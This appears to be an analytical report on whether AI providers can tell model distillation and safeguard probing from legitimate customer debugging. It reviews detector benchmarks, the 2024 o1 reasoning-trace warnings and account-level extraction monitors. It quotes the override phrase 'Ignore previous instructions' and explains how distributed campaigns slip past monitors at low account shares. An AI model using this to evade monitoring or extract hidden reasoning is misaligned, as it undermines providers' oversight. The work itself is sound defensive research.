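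An engineer at a rival laboratory asks the model why its suggested fix for a page that won't load on the laboratory's website didn't work. The request concerns ordinary code and reveals nothing secret, but the terms don't allow the laboratory to use the model. Anthropic similarly restricts access by place and ownership, and doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

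The engineer's purpose seems harmless if the bug is on a web page. If the bug is in the software that trains the rival model, the engineer still only wants to fix it, but the employer wants a better competitor to the provider's product. So anyone who defines adversarial probing by purpose has to specify whose purpose counts and how far ahead to look. The accusers don't make this clear. The NSA, CISA and FBI mention MiniMax's use of Claude Code for internal software development in the same paragraph as its distillation, and Anthropic's September report likewise covers Alibaba's use of Claude to build internal infrastructure.

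In the last case, the insurer has fixed its refusals and kept the transcripts. Six months later, it uses them to train its own small model because that model would be cheaper to run. Nobody at the insurer had thought of this when the engineer sent the queries, so no monitor could have detected the purpose then. The requests for summaries revealed nothing secret, although the requests for reasoning would count as adversarial by act. The terms allowed the queries but don't allow the training, which happens on the insurer's own computers, where the provider keeps no logs.

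If a monitor flags all four accounts at the time of the queries, and no others, the provider's choice of definition decides how well the monitor has done:

| Flagged account | By purpose | By act | By permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher testing safeguards without approval | False positive | Correct | Correct |
| Buyer benchmarking from ten accounts | False positive | False positive | Correct |
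| Rival laboratory's engineer with a website bug | False positive | False positive | Correct |
| Customer who later trains a model on the transcripts | False positive | Correct, because of the requests for reasoning | False positive |

The monitor's precision is 0% by purpose, 50% by act and 75% by permission. Its flags are the same in each column.

### Choosing a definition

Anthropic's September report describes a real case similar to that of the customer who reuses transcripts. It says that SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries such as routing services. The people who wrote those prompts had no part in training SenseTime's model, and a provider could have examined all their queries without finding anything adversarial.

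According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers, Anthropic says, was an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company. The engineer wanted working software, while Moonshot wanted both an answer to pass on and training data, and the same request served both of them. A provider judging the request by its purpose would find it benign if it considered the engineer who wrote it, but adversarial if it considered the account that sent it.

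A provider writes its own terms and can check some of them against account data, so permission may look like the easiest definition to apply. However, it measures compliance with those terms, which may have little to do with harm. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Distilling that model appears to be authorised distillation by the Frontier Model Forum's definition, yet the advisory lists it alongside copying from Claude. Courts also don't always treat the terms as decisive. Greenberg Traurig's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions a 2003 case in which the court found that using software robots to extract proprietary data was misappropriation, even though the website did not explicitly restrict it.

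One advantage of judging by act is that a reviewer can often do it from the text. Anthropic's "reasoning extraction" category works roughly this way. But it's hard to say what counts as a secret. Gershenson and Pope raise this problem for trade-secret law, which doesn't protect information that others can readily ascertain. They wonder what isn't readily ascertainable if any user with an account can get information by asking for it. A provider has a similar problem with refusals. Customers learn something about where a safeguard lies from every refusal, so a strict definition by act would count a customer's next attempt as probing.

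The insurer's engineer and the prober sent the same 300 variants, which reveal the same facts about what the model refuses. They are equally adversarial if judged by their acts. Judging by permission gives the same result, because both tested a safeguard without approval, unless the provider's terms make an exception for customers who are fixing their own software. The two differ only in purpose, which the provider would also have to know to apply such an exception.

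A provider that wants to measure a detector therefore has to label a set of accounts another way. It could interview customers afterward, which would give some evidence of their purpose, though attackers would lie. It could have reviewers read the queries, but they would be labeling what customers did rather than why. The accounts it has already banned are the most convenient source of labels, but it presumably banned them for breaking its terms, often on linking evidence. A detector that did well on those labels would have learned to predict bans, and might still flag the engineer along with the prober.

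## What the wording of a single question shows

The simplest monitor checks each question separately for wording that suggests probing. Some OpenAI users seem to have encountered one in September 2024, when the company released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models with hidden reasoning.

### The o1 warnings of 2024

Soon after the release, users posted emails in which OpenAI told them to "halt this activity" or risk losing access to the new models. According to PC Gamer, a user called thebes wrote that the warning came whenever a prompt contained the words "reasoning trace". Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, posted that he got a policy warning in the chat after telling o1-mini not to tell him anything about its reasoning trace. PC Gamer took this as fairly concrete evidence that OpenAI had banned certain phrases regardless of context.

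Users disagreed about whether the phrase "reasoning trace" or the word "reasoning" alone triggered the emails, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*. In the emails, OpenAI accused users of "attempting to circumvent safeguards", and some of them were. 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models* describes enthusiasts using jailbreaks to try to get the raw reasoning as soon as the models came out. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla received one of the emails while attempting jailbreaks as security research. The accusation was accurate in his case, whatever he planned to do with the results, but Goodside had asked for the opposite of what a prober wants.

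People with ordinary questions also reported trouble. In *New reasoning models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that direct questions about how the model had reasoned failed "over and over in any variation". Another user asked the older GPT-4o a similar question, and it went through. Someone else got a policy warning in a conversation about music theory after pasting in a large piece of code. At least one user said OpenAI had lifted a false flag after a message to its support team.

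OpenAI itself confirmed much less. It said that it hid the raw reasoning, explained why, and said it was teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers to partly make up for the loss. It did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment on the warnings (*Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'*, 2024). Information about the trigger therefore comes from users' screenshots and guesses. Goodside's warning could have come from a list of forbidden phrases or from a classifier that had learned to react to the phrase. A user in the forum thread suggested either a scanner trained to spot people who want the reasoning or a refusal by o1 itself.

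OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a more recent description of the company's monitoring, lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among its tools. OpenAI says it then assesses the accounts and conversations these tools flag. A blocklist could still flag a message like Goodside's, but that assessment gives the company a chance to notice the mistake.

### Anthropic's "reasoning extraction" label

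Anthropic has published more about what sets off its own filter. Besides demands for the reasoning "verbatim or in full" and templates with a field for it, the common triggers of its "reasoning extraction" category include:

- a section for thinking, or a scratchpad, that the model has to fill in before it answers
- a field for reasoning in the input to a tool (a program the model can call)
- requests for the model's private notes or for a running log of its reasoning

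The person typing may not have written the wording in question. Anthropic warns that it can be in a system prompt, a tool's description or a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions. Customers may still ask for a brief explanation, supporting evidence or an overview of what the model did. They can also turn on the official summary of the model's thinking with a setting, without asking for it in the prompt.

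The label is based on the act rather than its purpose. This may be why Anthropic doesn't warn in the label's description that benign work can trigger it, as it does for all its other named categories. The category for help with competing AI models, by contrast, cites Anthropic's commercial terms, so it depends on permission.

The table applies the published examples to requests that the insurer's engineer might send. Anthropic gives examples rather than an exact rule, so the answers are only likely ones.

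| Request | Does the label apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Which part of this made you decline?" | No | A short explanation is enough |
| "Quote the sentences in the letter that made you decline" | No | The engineer wants exact words, but from the letter, as evidence |
| "Set out the reasoning behind your last answer" | Possibly | It could mean a short explanation or the full reasoning |
| "Repeat your reasoning word for word" | Yes | It demands the reasoning verbatim |
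| "Summarise this letter", with a field for reasoning in the output | Yes | It demands reasoning in a fixed format |
| "What instructions are you following?" | No | It concerns the system prompt, not the reasoning |
| One of the 300 variants of the letter | No | It asks only for a summary |

The prober would get the same answer for every row. The 300 variants would reveal the most about where the model refuses, and the label doesn't cover any of them.

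Of these rows, the insurer is most likely to trigger the one about the output field by accident. Developers have long asked models to write out their reasoning before answering because this often improves the answer, and many have built a field for it into their software. If the insurer's template has one, the model might refuse letters about burst pipes as well as house fires. The category name would then save the engineer a lot of work, because it would point to the template rather than the word "arson". Anthropic recommends no substitute model for these refusals. It tells customers to change the prompt, and to contact support if a reworded request still fails.

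### Classifiers that react to single words

Researchers have studied mistakes like Goodside's warning mainly in detectors of prompt injection. This attack hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email, to make the model disobey its user. The standard example is "Ignore previous instructions", and a detector can learn to react to the word "ignore" alone.

Li and Liu (2024) built a test for this habit in *InjecGuard*. They ranked words by frequency, once in known attacks and once in ordinary requests, and kept those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words unrelated to attacks, leaving 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these trigger words, and the researchers checked them by hand. Every sentence in the resulting set, called NotInject, is harmless, so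 any flag is a false positive.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks detected in other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu's own) | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 28.3% |

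PromptGuard flagged harmless sentences with trigger words slightly more often than it flagged attacks, so its flag is no evidence that a text containing such words is an attack. ProtectAIv2 misclassified a question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning in some code. Li and Liu found that it gave most of the weight to the word "ignore".

Retraining can at least partly remove this tendency. Li and Liu fed their own detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which ones it classified as attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while its detection rate rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%.

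A detector that does well on NotInject may still do badly elsewhere. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on about 24,000 requests from several public collections. Each detector scores a text and flags it if the score passes a threshold, so a higher threshold gives fewer false positives but misses more attacks. To compare the detectors fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold to give the same false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, InjecGuard caught 20.4% of attacks, PromptGuard caught 12.8%, and the researchers' own detector, also called PromptShield, caught 94.8%. At 0.1%, PromptShield still caught 65.3%, while PromptGuard caught 9.4%.

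The figures for PromptShield probably overstate its performance somewhat, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data, which they regret in the paper, and trained the detector on their own benchmark's training data. Their experiments also show that a detector trained without ordinary chat messages raises many more false alarms on such messages.

PromptShield treats every chat message as benign because users are unlikely to inject instructions into their own conversations. This is reasonable for prompt injection, but it means that a question about the model's hidden reasoning counts as benign whether it comes from an engineer or a prober. A detector could therefore score perfectly on PromptShield without being able to tell the two apart.

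Newer models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, the worst it tested, flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, and WildGuard's from 0.9% to 2.7%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. Part of the improvement may be because several of these models screen mainly for harmful content and less for injected instructions. LlamaGuard3 scored almost perfectly on NotInject in 2024 but missed most of the attacks. *CAPTURE* (2025) makes the test more realistic by putting NotInject's trigger words into harmless requests that suit a particular application, such as one about films or stocks.

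Other harmless features of a text also cause false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a system that wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate texts, mostly ones that read like instructions, such as technical documentation. Checking what the model did with a text helped correct some of these errors. In *PIShield* (2025), several detectors had extremely high false-positive rates on long documents. Sometimes the cause isn't obvious. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a later version of PromptGuard flagged 10.8% of school maths problems in one run and 4.2% in another.

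A debugging message tends to have several of these features. The insurer's engineer might paste in a long letter, the refusal and a system prompt full of lines such as "ignore any request to discuss crime", and then ask which instruction the model followed.

### Reading intent from one message

A language model can use a whole sentence to work out what the person wants, so it should avoid the crudest of these mistakes. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested this at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They used 159 attacks generated by GPT-4o and 770 harmless messages from real public-service chatbots, deliberately including some that look like attacks, such as complicated instructions to the chatbot. Each judge model had to identify a message's intent, assess the possible harm and criticise its own draft verdict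 before deciding.

Le and colleagues report precision and detection rates, from which these counts follow:

| Detector | Attacks flagged, out of 159 | Harmless messages flagged, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (later version) | 25 | 37 |
| ProtectAI | 63 | 133 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 146 | 37 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 125 | 3 |

GPT-5.1 caught five times as many attacks as PromptGuard and raised about a twelfth as many false alarms. Real people wrote the test's harmless messages and a model wrote the attacks, so the two could differ in style as well as intent, which may have made them easier to tell apart than in real traffic.

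The judges didn't have to determine why someone made a request. Their instructions were to disregard any claim that it was for a novel or for research, and to assess the core request. They were also to treat a request to reveal the system prompt as an attempt to get around the safeguards. They would therefore flag an engineer who asked the insurer's own assistant to show its system prompt, even if the engineer had written that prompt. The judges' format also requires a written rationale before the verdict, which somewhat resembles the fields that trigger Anthropic's reasoning extraction label, so GovTech's tool for catching attacks might need rewriting before it could run on the newest Claude models.

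*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their answers when only the intent changes. It used 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four people reviewed the result.

The researchers then scored the answers of 20 models in two ways. Mean safety is the share of all answers that are safe. Triplet safety is the share of sets in which the model answers all three versions safely. If a model answers ten sets and three of its 30 answers are unsafe, its mean safety is 90%. Its triplet safety is 70% if the unsafe answers fall in three different sets, but 90% if they all fall in one. Models with similar mean safety often differed a good deal in triplet safety, so some were much less consistent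 than one would expect from their averages. Rewording an ambiguous request without changing its meaning often turned a safe answer into an unsafe one.

Requests for explanations and for troubleshooting had some of the lowest triplet safety. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an explanation of how something works or fails can help an attacker even if it contains no instructions. Customer debugging consists largely of these two kinds of request, although the ones in this test were about topics such as dangerous substances and breaking into computer systems.

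A model that scores low in OpenSafeIntent may have misread the intent, or it may have understood the intent and still answered badly. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities by scoring separately whether a model recovers the intent behind a prompt and whether its response is safe. The paper uses 640 prompts, including 80 benign and 80 ambiguous controls.

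*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that classifiers judge prompts more accurately when they are trained to state the user's intent first. During that training, a second model compares each stated intent with a reference description of the same prompt, so the "true" intent is what a careful reader would infer from the text. OpenSafeIntent has the same limit, because the intent was written into the wording of its prompts. These tests can show whether a model identifies the intent a message conveys. They can't show whether it can tell a prober from the engineer when both send the same words, since the words convey the engineer's intent in either case.

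OpenAI has moved some of its training away from this problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) still includes a prompt for grading a user's last message as benign, unclear or malicious. One of its examples of an unclear message is a request for code to get back into the user's own account, which could also be used to break into someone else's. But the paper's method trains the model on whether its output is safe, and judging that doesn't require determining the user's intent. In the house-fire letter example, a model trained this way would give both the engineer and the prober their summary, since the summary harms nobody. The prober could still learn which requests the model refuses.

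None of these benchmarks reports a result for introspective questions. NotInject's sentences cover everyday life, technical work, fiction and several languages. The closest of OpenSafeIntent's seven domains of harm is evasion and circumvention, which covers hiding wrongdoing and getting past safeguards, not a model's account of itself. Nayan and colleagues tested a detector of attempts to steal system prompts, but their harmless single questions came mostly from general collections of maths problems, film reviews, reading comprehension and everyday instructions. A detector could do very well on that mixture by treating every question about the model as an attack.

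### Which words carry information

A feature of the wording is informative if probers use it much more often than customers do. The ratio between the two rates measures how much:

ratio = (share of probing questions with the feature) / (share of debugging questions with the feature)

Before reading a question, a provider has some estimate of the odds that it comes from a prober. If the wording has a particular feature, the provider should multiply those odds by a ratio, which is the share of probing questions with that feature divided by the share of debugging questions with it. If 60% of probing questions and 40% of debugging questions contain the word "reasoning", the ratio is 1.5, and the word hardly matters. If 20% of probing questions but only 1% of debugging questions demand the hidden reasoning word for word, the ratio is 20, and the demand would be strong evidence of probing. These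 percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for introspective questions.

Existing research does suggest which ratios are high. Nayan and colleagues treat a direct demand to print or reveal the system prompt, or an order to ignore earlier instructions, as a strong sign of probing even in a single message. They consider a question about the model's "guidelines" harmless by itself, and say a request for "precise wording" may just be a clarification. Anthropic similarly distinguishes requests for verbatim reasoning from requests for a short explanation.

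The important sign in these examples is a demand for the exact text of something the provider or developer has hidden. The words "verbatim", "reasoning" and "system prompt" mean little on their own, since the engineer might want an exact quotation from the claim letter, and a customer can hardly ask about a refusal without using words like the other two. A fixed format for reasoning is stronger evidence than any of these words alone, but weaker than the combination. Distillers use it, but so does a lot of ordinary software. Anthropic's low count of false positives doesn't show which use is more common if refusing an honest template counts as correct.

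Even the most suspicious wording can have an innocent purpose. An engineer at an insurance company may ask the assistant to repeat its system prompt exactly, to check that the company's software is sending the current version. The company owns that text, so the engineer's request exposes no secret, but someone outside the company could type the same sentence to steal the prompt.

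## What patterns across many queries and accounts show

A provider that can't judge a question by its wording can look at what else the account asks. Stealing a system prompt may take only one question, but copying a model takes many thousands, and even the prober with the house-fire letter sent 300. Anthropic distinguishes a distillation attack from normal use by the pattern of queries. Its sample prompt about an expert data analyst may look harmless on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

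Customers who debug leave patterns too, so a monitor of this kind is only useful here if their patterns differ from an attacker's.

### From single queries to streams

Researchers were monitoring sequences of queries before chatbots became common. In 2019 Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published PRADA, a method for detecting attempts to extract image classifiers. In these attacks, the attacker sends pictures to the classifier and trains another model on the labels it returns. PRADA measured how far each new picture was from the most similar one the same account had already sent. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers often used synthetic pictures to learn more from each query, which distorted the curve. PRADA raised an alarm when the distortion was large enough.

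*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that in its own main tests PRADA detected every attack without a false positive. When Liu, Guo and Dong tried the original method on text, it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users' streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so a flag was no evidence of an attack.

SEAT, another detector designed for images, had similar trouble. It counts the near-duplicate pairs among an account's queries. On text, it flagged 14.3% of ordinary accounts and 15.0% of attackers' accounts. Debugging would be an especially bad case for SEAT because nearly all of the 44,850 pairs among the engineer's 300 variants are near-duplicates. Someone collecting training data usually wants more variety, so SEAT could well flag more engineers than distillers.

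### Comparing a window of traffic with past traffic

Liu and colleagues designed their own detector for text. It doesn't look for suspicious queries at all, because extraction queries are often ordinary sentences or exam questions. Instead it tests whether a whole batch of queries differs from past benign traffic:

1. Take a window of traffic, which was 1,500 queries in the main tests. It can come from one account or from many.
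2. Turn each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Draw a batch of 1,500 past benign queries and calculate how much it differs from the window.
4. Repeat this with 20 benign batches and average the results.
5. Flag the window if the average is above a threshold.

The measure of difference in the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gao and colleagues' test also uses to compare a model's answers with those of a trusted copy. In words, its square is:

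MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the benign batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

In symbols, x₁ to xₘ are the queries in the window, y₁ to yₙ are the benign queries, and k is the similarity of two queries, which is near 1 if they mean almost the same and falls towards 0 as they grow apart:

MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

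The first two sums leave out the comparison of a query with itself.

If the average similarity is 0.5 both within each batch and between them, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0, so the window looks like ordinary traffic. If a distiller sends varied questions on one subject, with a similarity of 0.7 among themselves and 0.4 to the benign batch, the result is 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the insurer's engineer runs the 300 variants five times each, they fill a window of 1,500. Their similarity might be 0.95 among themselves and 0.4 to the benign batch, which gives 0.95 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.65. These similarities are invented, but it is plausible that the engineer would differ more from ordinary traffic than the distiller does.

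Liu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of benign batches and taking the value that 95% of the pairs stayed below. They used no examples of attacks, which helps a provider that doesn't know what the next attack will look like. The threshold flagged only 0.3% of benign windows, rather than the expected 5% or so, apparently because averaging over 20 batches makes the score steadier. With a single benign batch per window, the rate was 5.3%.

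The table compares the detector with two others that Liu and colleagues adapted to the same data. One measures how far queries lie from the centre of the benign queries (the Mahalanobis distance), and the other is a version of PRADA.

| Attack queries in the window | Windows flagged by MMD | By Mahalanobis distance | By adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
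| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

These figures are averages over 14 pairings of an attack with a kind of benign traffic. For the 59% average, individual results ranged from 4% in the two hardest pairings to 100% in the two easiest. Detection also depended on the size of the window. In a test on five of the pairings, when attackers sent 5% of the queries, the detector caught 74.4% of windows with 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows with 100.

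### What counted as benign

The 0.3% false-positive rate depends on the benign traffic, none of which resembled debugging. Most of it came from public datasets for training and testing language software, including film reviews, news articles, examples of hate speech, and questions about short passages. The only real conversations were medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT.

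The benign windows were also random samples from the same dataset as the batches used for comparison, so the rate shows how often one random batch of film reviews looks unlike others. The queries a real customer sends in an afternoon are rarely a random sample. If the engineer's 300 variants of one letter arrived with 1,200 unrelated queries, they would make up 20% of the window. The detector seldom missed attacks at that share, so it would probably flag the engineer's variants too.

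In one pairing, the attack used questions from a reading test inside a fixed template, while the benign traffic used the test's original questions without a template. The detector caught this attack every time, even when it made up only 5% of the window. Much of what it detected may have been the template, and the insurer's software also puts every letter into a template.

A provider could compare the insurer's traffic with the insurer's own past traffic instead of everyone's. The detector would then not flag the insurer merely for sending claim letters. But 1,500 copies of one letter about a fire would still differ from months of varied letters, so the debugging would stand out as a change in the customer's behaviour.

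The detector also needs a benign history. When Liu and colleagues deliberately made 1% of the history attack queries, the detector flagged only 1.1% of ordinary users' windows. At 5%, it flagged 62.7% of them, because clean traffic now looked different from the mixed history. A provider that builds this history from its own logs may not know how much of it came from attackers.

### Khilar's tests on real chat traffic

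In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) asked what a provider can learn from queries when an attacker spreads them over many accounts and no evidence links those accounts. Khilar tested monitors on many weeks of traffic from real people, again taken from WildChat but this time on all subjects, and treated each hashed IP address as one account.

Khilar developed the monitors on about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, using the last 24 weeks for testing. Repeatedly adjusting a detector on the same weeks can fit it to the quirks of those weeks, so Khilar froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not been used to develop it. Khilar also recorded 184 predictions before the experiments, and 74 of them failed.

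Khilar simulated the attacks, typically by replacing 50 ordinary accounts with 50 that belonged to one campaign. The campaign accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or roughly 33 each, which matched the volume of ordinary users. In the main campaign the queries were maths problems from a dataset made for training models.

The monitor first summarises the topics that each account asks about and allows for what was popular in the preceding four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal traffic in the same way. Once it has a group, it calculates a score:

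score = log(concentration on a broad topic) − log(concentration on near-duplicates)

A group gets a high score if it asks many different questions about one subject, and a lower score if it keeps sending almost the same text. The monitor raises an alarm if a group's score is higher than about 99% of scores from past weeks.

Khilar insists on using whole past weeks for this comparison. Ordinary accounts often behave alike because students have the same homework or a company's scripts send the same kind of prompt. Shuffling queries among accounts would remove this benign coordination from the comparison and make the real weeks look suspicious.

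Week-to-week changes in traffic made the MMD detector raise too many false alarms. Its threshold was meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, but it raised alarms in 11.6% of the tests without an attack. It caught 60% of the maths campaigns, while Khilar's main detector, the two-scale test, caught 93% and had false alarms in 0.7% of cases. The 0.3% figure from Liu and colleagues did not hold for traffic that changes over time, even without debugging added.

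Monitors that considered each account separately caught at most 1% of these campaigns, which is unsurprising because Khilar gave every campaign account an ordinary volume of queries. The two-scale test did well on maths, but it caught 62% of campaigns that used programming problems and only 1% of those that used a broad mixture of instructions. Its success evidently depended heavily on how broad the questions were.

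### A test suite that looks like distillation

Khilar then simulated a benign team testing a model on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems. The team divided the problems among 3 or 10 accounts. In the development weeks, the team set off the two-scale test 79% to 80% of the time, and distillation set it off 79% of the time.

This detector's results were much the same in the 17 later weeks. The table also includes two variants that choose the suspicious group differently. Hollowed selection checks only whether accounts differ from normal traffic in the same direction, regardless of how unusual each account is. Multi-outlier selection examines up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

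| Detector | False alarms | Distillation from 50 accounts | Benign team with 10 accounts | Benign team with 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test | 1.8% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed selection | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 1.9% | 97% | 97% | 93% |

Hollowed selection raised fewer alarms about the team with three accounts, probably because it responds to many accounts acting together. With ten accounts, the team triggered it every time, so this would help a small team but not a large one.

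Khilar designed the two-scale score on the theory that distillers remove duplicates from their questions and ordinary groups don't. Further tests contradicted this. Maths problems written by people set off the detector more often than generated ones (94% against 79%), and adding exact repeats to a campaign lowered detection only from 79% to 73%. Khilar concluded that the detector responds to a coordinated shift of topic rather than to extraction. A benign team running MMLU, a test that covers many subjects, set it off in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

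The insurer's test suite is closer to the maths problems than to MMLU because it covers a single subject that is rare in general traffic. If several engineers at the insurer reran the saved letters after a model update, this detector would probably classify their queries as a campaign to copy the model's skill at summarising insurance claims.

The 300 variants of the house-fire letter, by contrast, are as concentrated at the near-duplicate level as at the topic level, so the two parts of the score should nearly cancel. The MMD detector would probably flag the engineer, while the two-scale test probably would not.

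The false-alarm rates in the table count only alarms caused by whatever groups were already present in consumer chat, and exclude the benign teams Khilar added separately. Companies that connect software to a model run far more test suites than people chatting with ChatGPT do, so the rate is probably higher on business traffic. How much higher is unknown, because only providers have logs of business traffic.

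Even in consumer chat, the level of benign coordination changed over time. In the development weeks, Khilar's measure of how strongly accounts moved together was 1.14 times what it would be if their queries were shuffled, and in the later weeks it was 2.22 times. A threshold that works in one period may therefore be wrong for the next.

### How far the results reach

The 17 later weeks are the better evidence, but there are few of them. Khilar notes that hollowed selection had no false alarms in 960 test windows from the development period. Windows from the same week share users and events, so Khilar counts only 24 independent observations, which are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 12%. If all 960 windows were independent, the true rate would very likely be below 0.3%.

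Attackers also made up a much larger share of accounts than a provider would normally face. Campaign accounts were 14% to 50% of the accounts in a test window, whereas a campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. When Khilar reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no detector achieved useful detection at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Part of the difficulty was finding the right group of accounts. In one set of larger populations, detection by the two-scale test fell from 100% to zero as the share of campaign accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%, even though Khilar chose the thresholds with hindsight, which a provider can't do. The campaign's accounts would have scored above the threshold if examined together, but the detector picked other accounts. Linking evidence helped greatly. If the provider already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts, searching for accounts with similar behaviour raised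 the total found to between 96% and 100%, although this test also used hindsight and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

Attackers who adapt to a monitor can reduce detection sharply, sometimes to zero, though in several tests they also learned less from the model.

When the two-scale test raised an alarm in the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so Khilar recommends using an alarm to direct human review. This precision was measured in tests that contained a campaign. In a week with a benign team instead, a reviewer could receive a list made up almost entirely of that team's accounts.

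None of these experiments directly simulated customer debugging. Khilar's maths team measured a model's ability, which resembles running a test suite but not finding out why a letter was refused. The study also left out accounts with few queries and did not test timing, a signal the published warnings emphasise.

### What the published signals are worth

Anthropic lists three hallmarks of distillation: a massive volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content especially valuable for training a model. It also took the synchronised traffic from DeepSeek's accounts as a sign that one system was spreading work across them.

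The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for some of the same patterns. According to CyberInsider, their list includes new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, automated activity around the clock, company-sized traffic from consumer subscriptions, and coordinated behaviour across different ways of accessing a model. SecureWorld adds frequent switching between models, which customers also do when comparing them.

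SecureWorld reports that the agencies describe thousands to millions of queries on a single topic as "far exceeding legitimate use". Millions may well exceed it, but the engineer may send 1,500 queries about one fire, so the lower end of that range includes ordinary debugging. According to *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting models from extraction, heavy legitimate use and distributed extraction can overlap in volume and content, so providers keep false-positive rates low and let some attacks through.

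A shared template can be more informative, depending on who shares it. Khilar recounts that Anthropic linked the accounts in the Alibaba campaign because they all used one fixed prompt. If 20 accounts at the insurer share a template, their common employer explains it. If 20 apparently unrelated accounts share one, the provider has more reason to investigate, though the account holders may have installed the same popular tool. The provider needs account data as well as the queries to tell these cases apart.

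Providers have not published how often debugging customers show each of these signals, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on the experiments that apply.

| Signal | Adversarial reading | Debugging reading | How much it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High volume | Collecting answers to train another model | Repeating tests because the model's answers vary | Little in the thousands; more in the millions, or when a consumer subscription carries a company's traffic |
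| Shared template | One operator behind many accounts | One company's software, or a tool that many customers use | Little within one company; a moderate amount between accounts with no known connection |
| Narrow topic | Copying one valuable skill | Testing the one task the customer needs | Very little; Khilar's main detector flagged both about equally often |
| Synchronised timing | One system dividing work among accounts | Scheduled tests, or a team reacting to the same model update | Probably little by itself; neither Khilar nor Liu and colleagues tested it |
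| Round-the-clock use | Automated collection | Hourly checks for a changed model, or software that serves customers at night | Very little for business accounts; some for subscriptions meant for one person |
| New accounts at their limits | Replacing accounts that the provider has banned | A new customer or consultant running an existing test suite | Some, since most customers probably build up their use gradually |
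| Systematic variation | Mapping where a safeguard takes effect | Finding the words that cause a refusal | None when the variations are the same, as with the house-fire letter |

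## Why queries alone may be unable to settle the matter

Better training data or longer windows of traffic could improve any of these detectors. Neither would help with the engineer and the prober who send the same 300 queries, because nothing in the text separates them. The argument has four steps:

1. A query-only monitor receives what accounts ask, and nothing else.
2. Some customers ask exactly what an attacker would ask.
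3. A monitor that receives identical evidence must give identical verdicts.
4. So it can catch those attackers only by flagging those customers as well.

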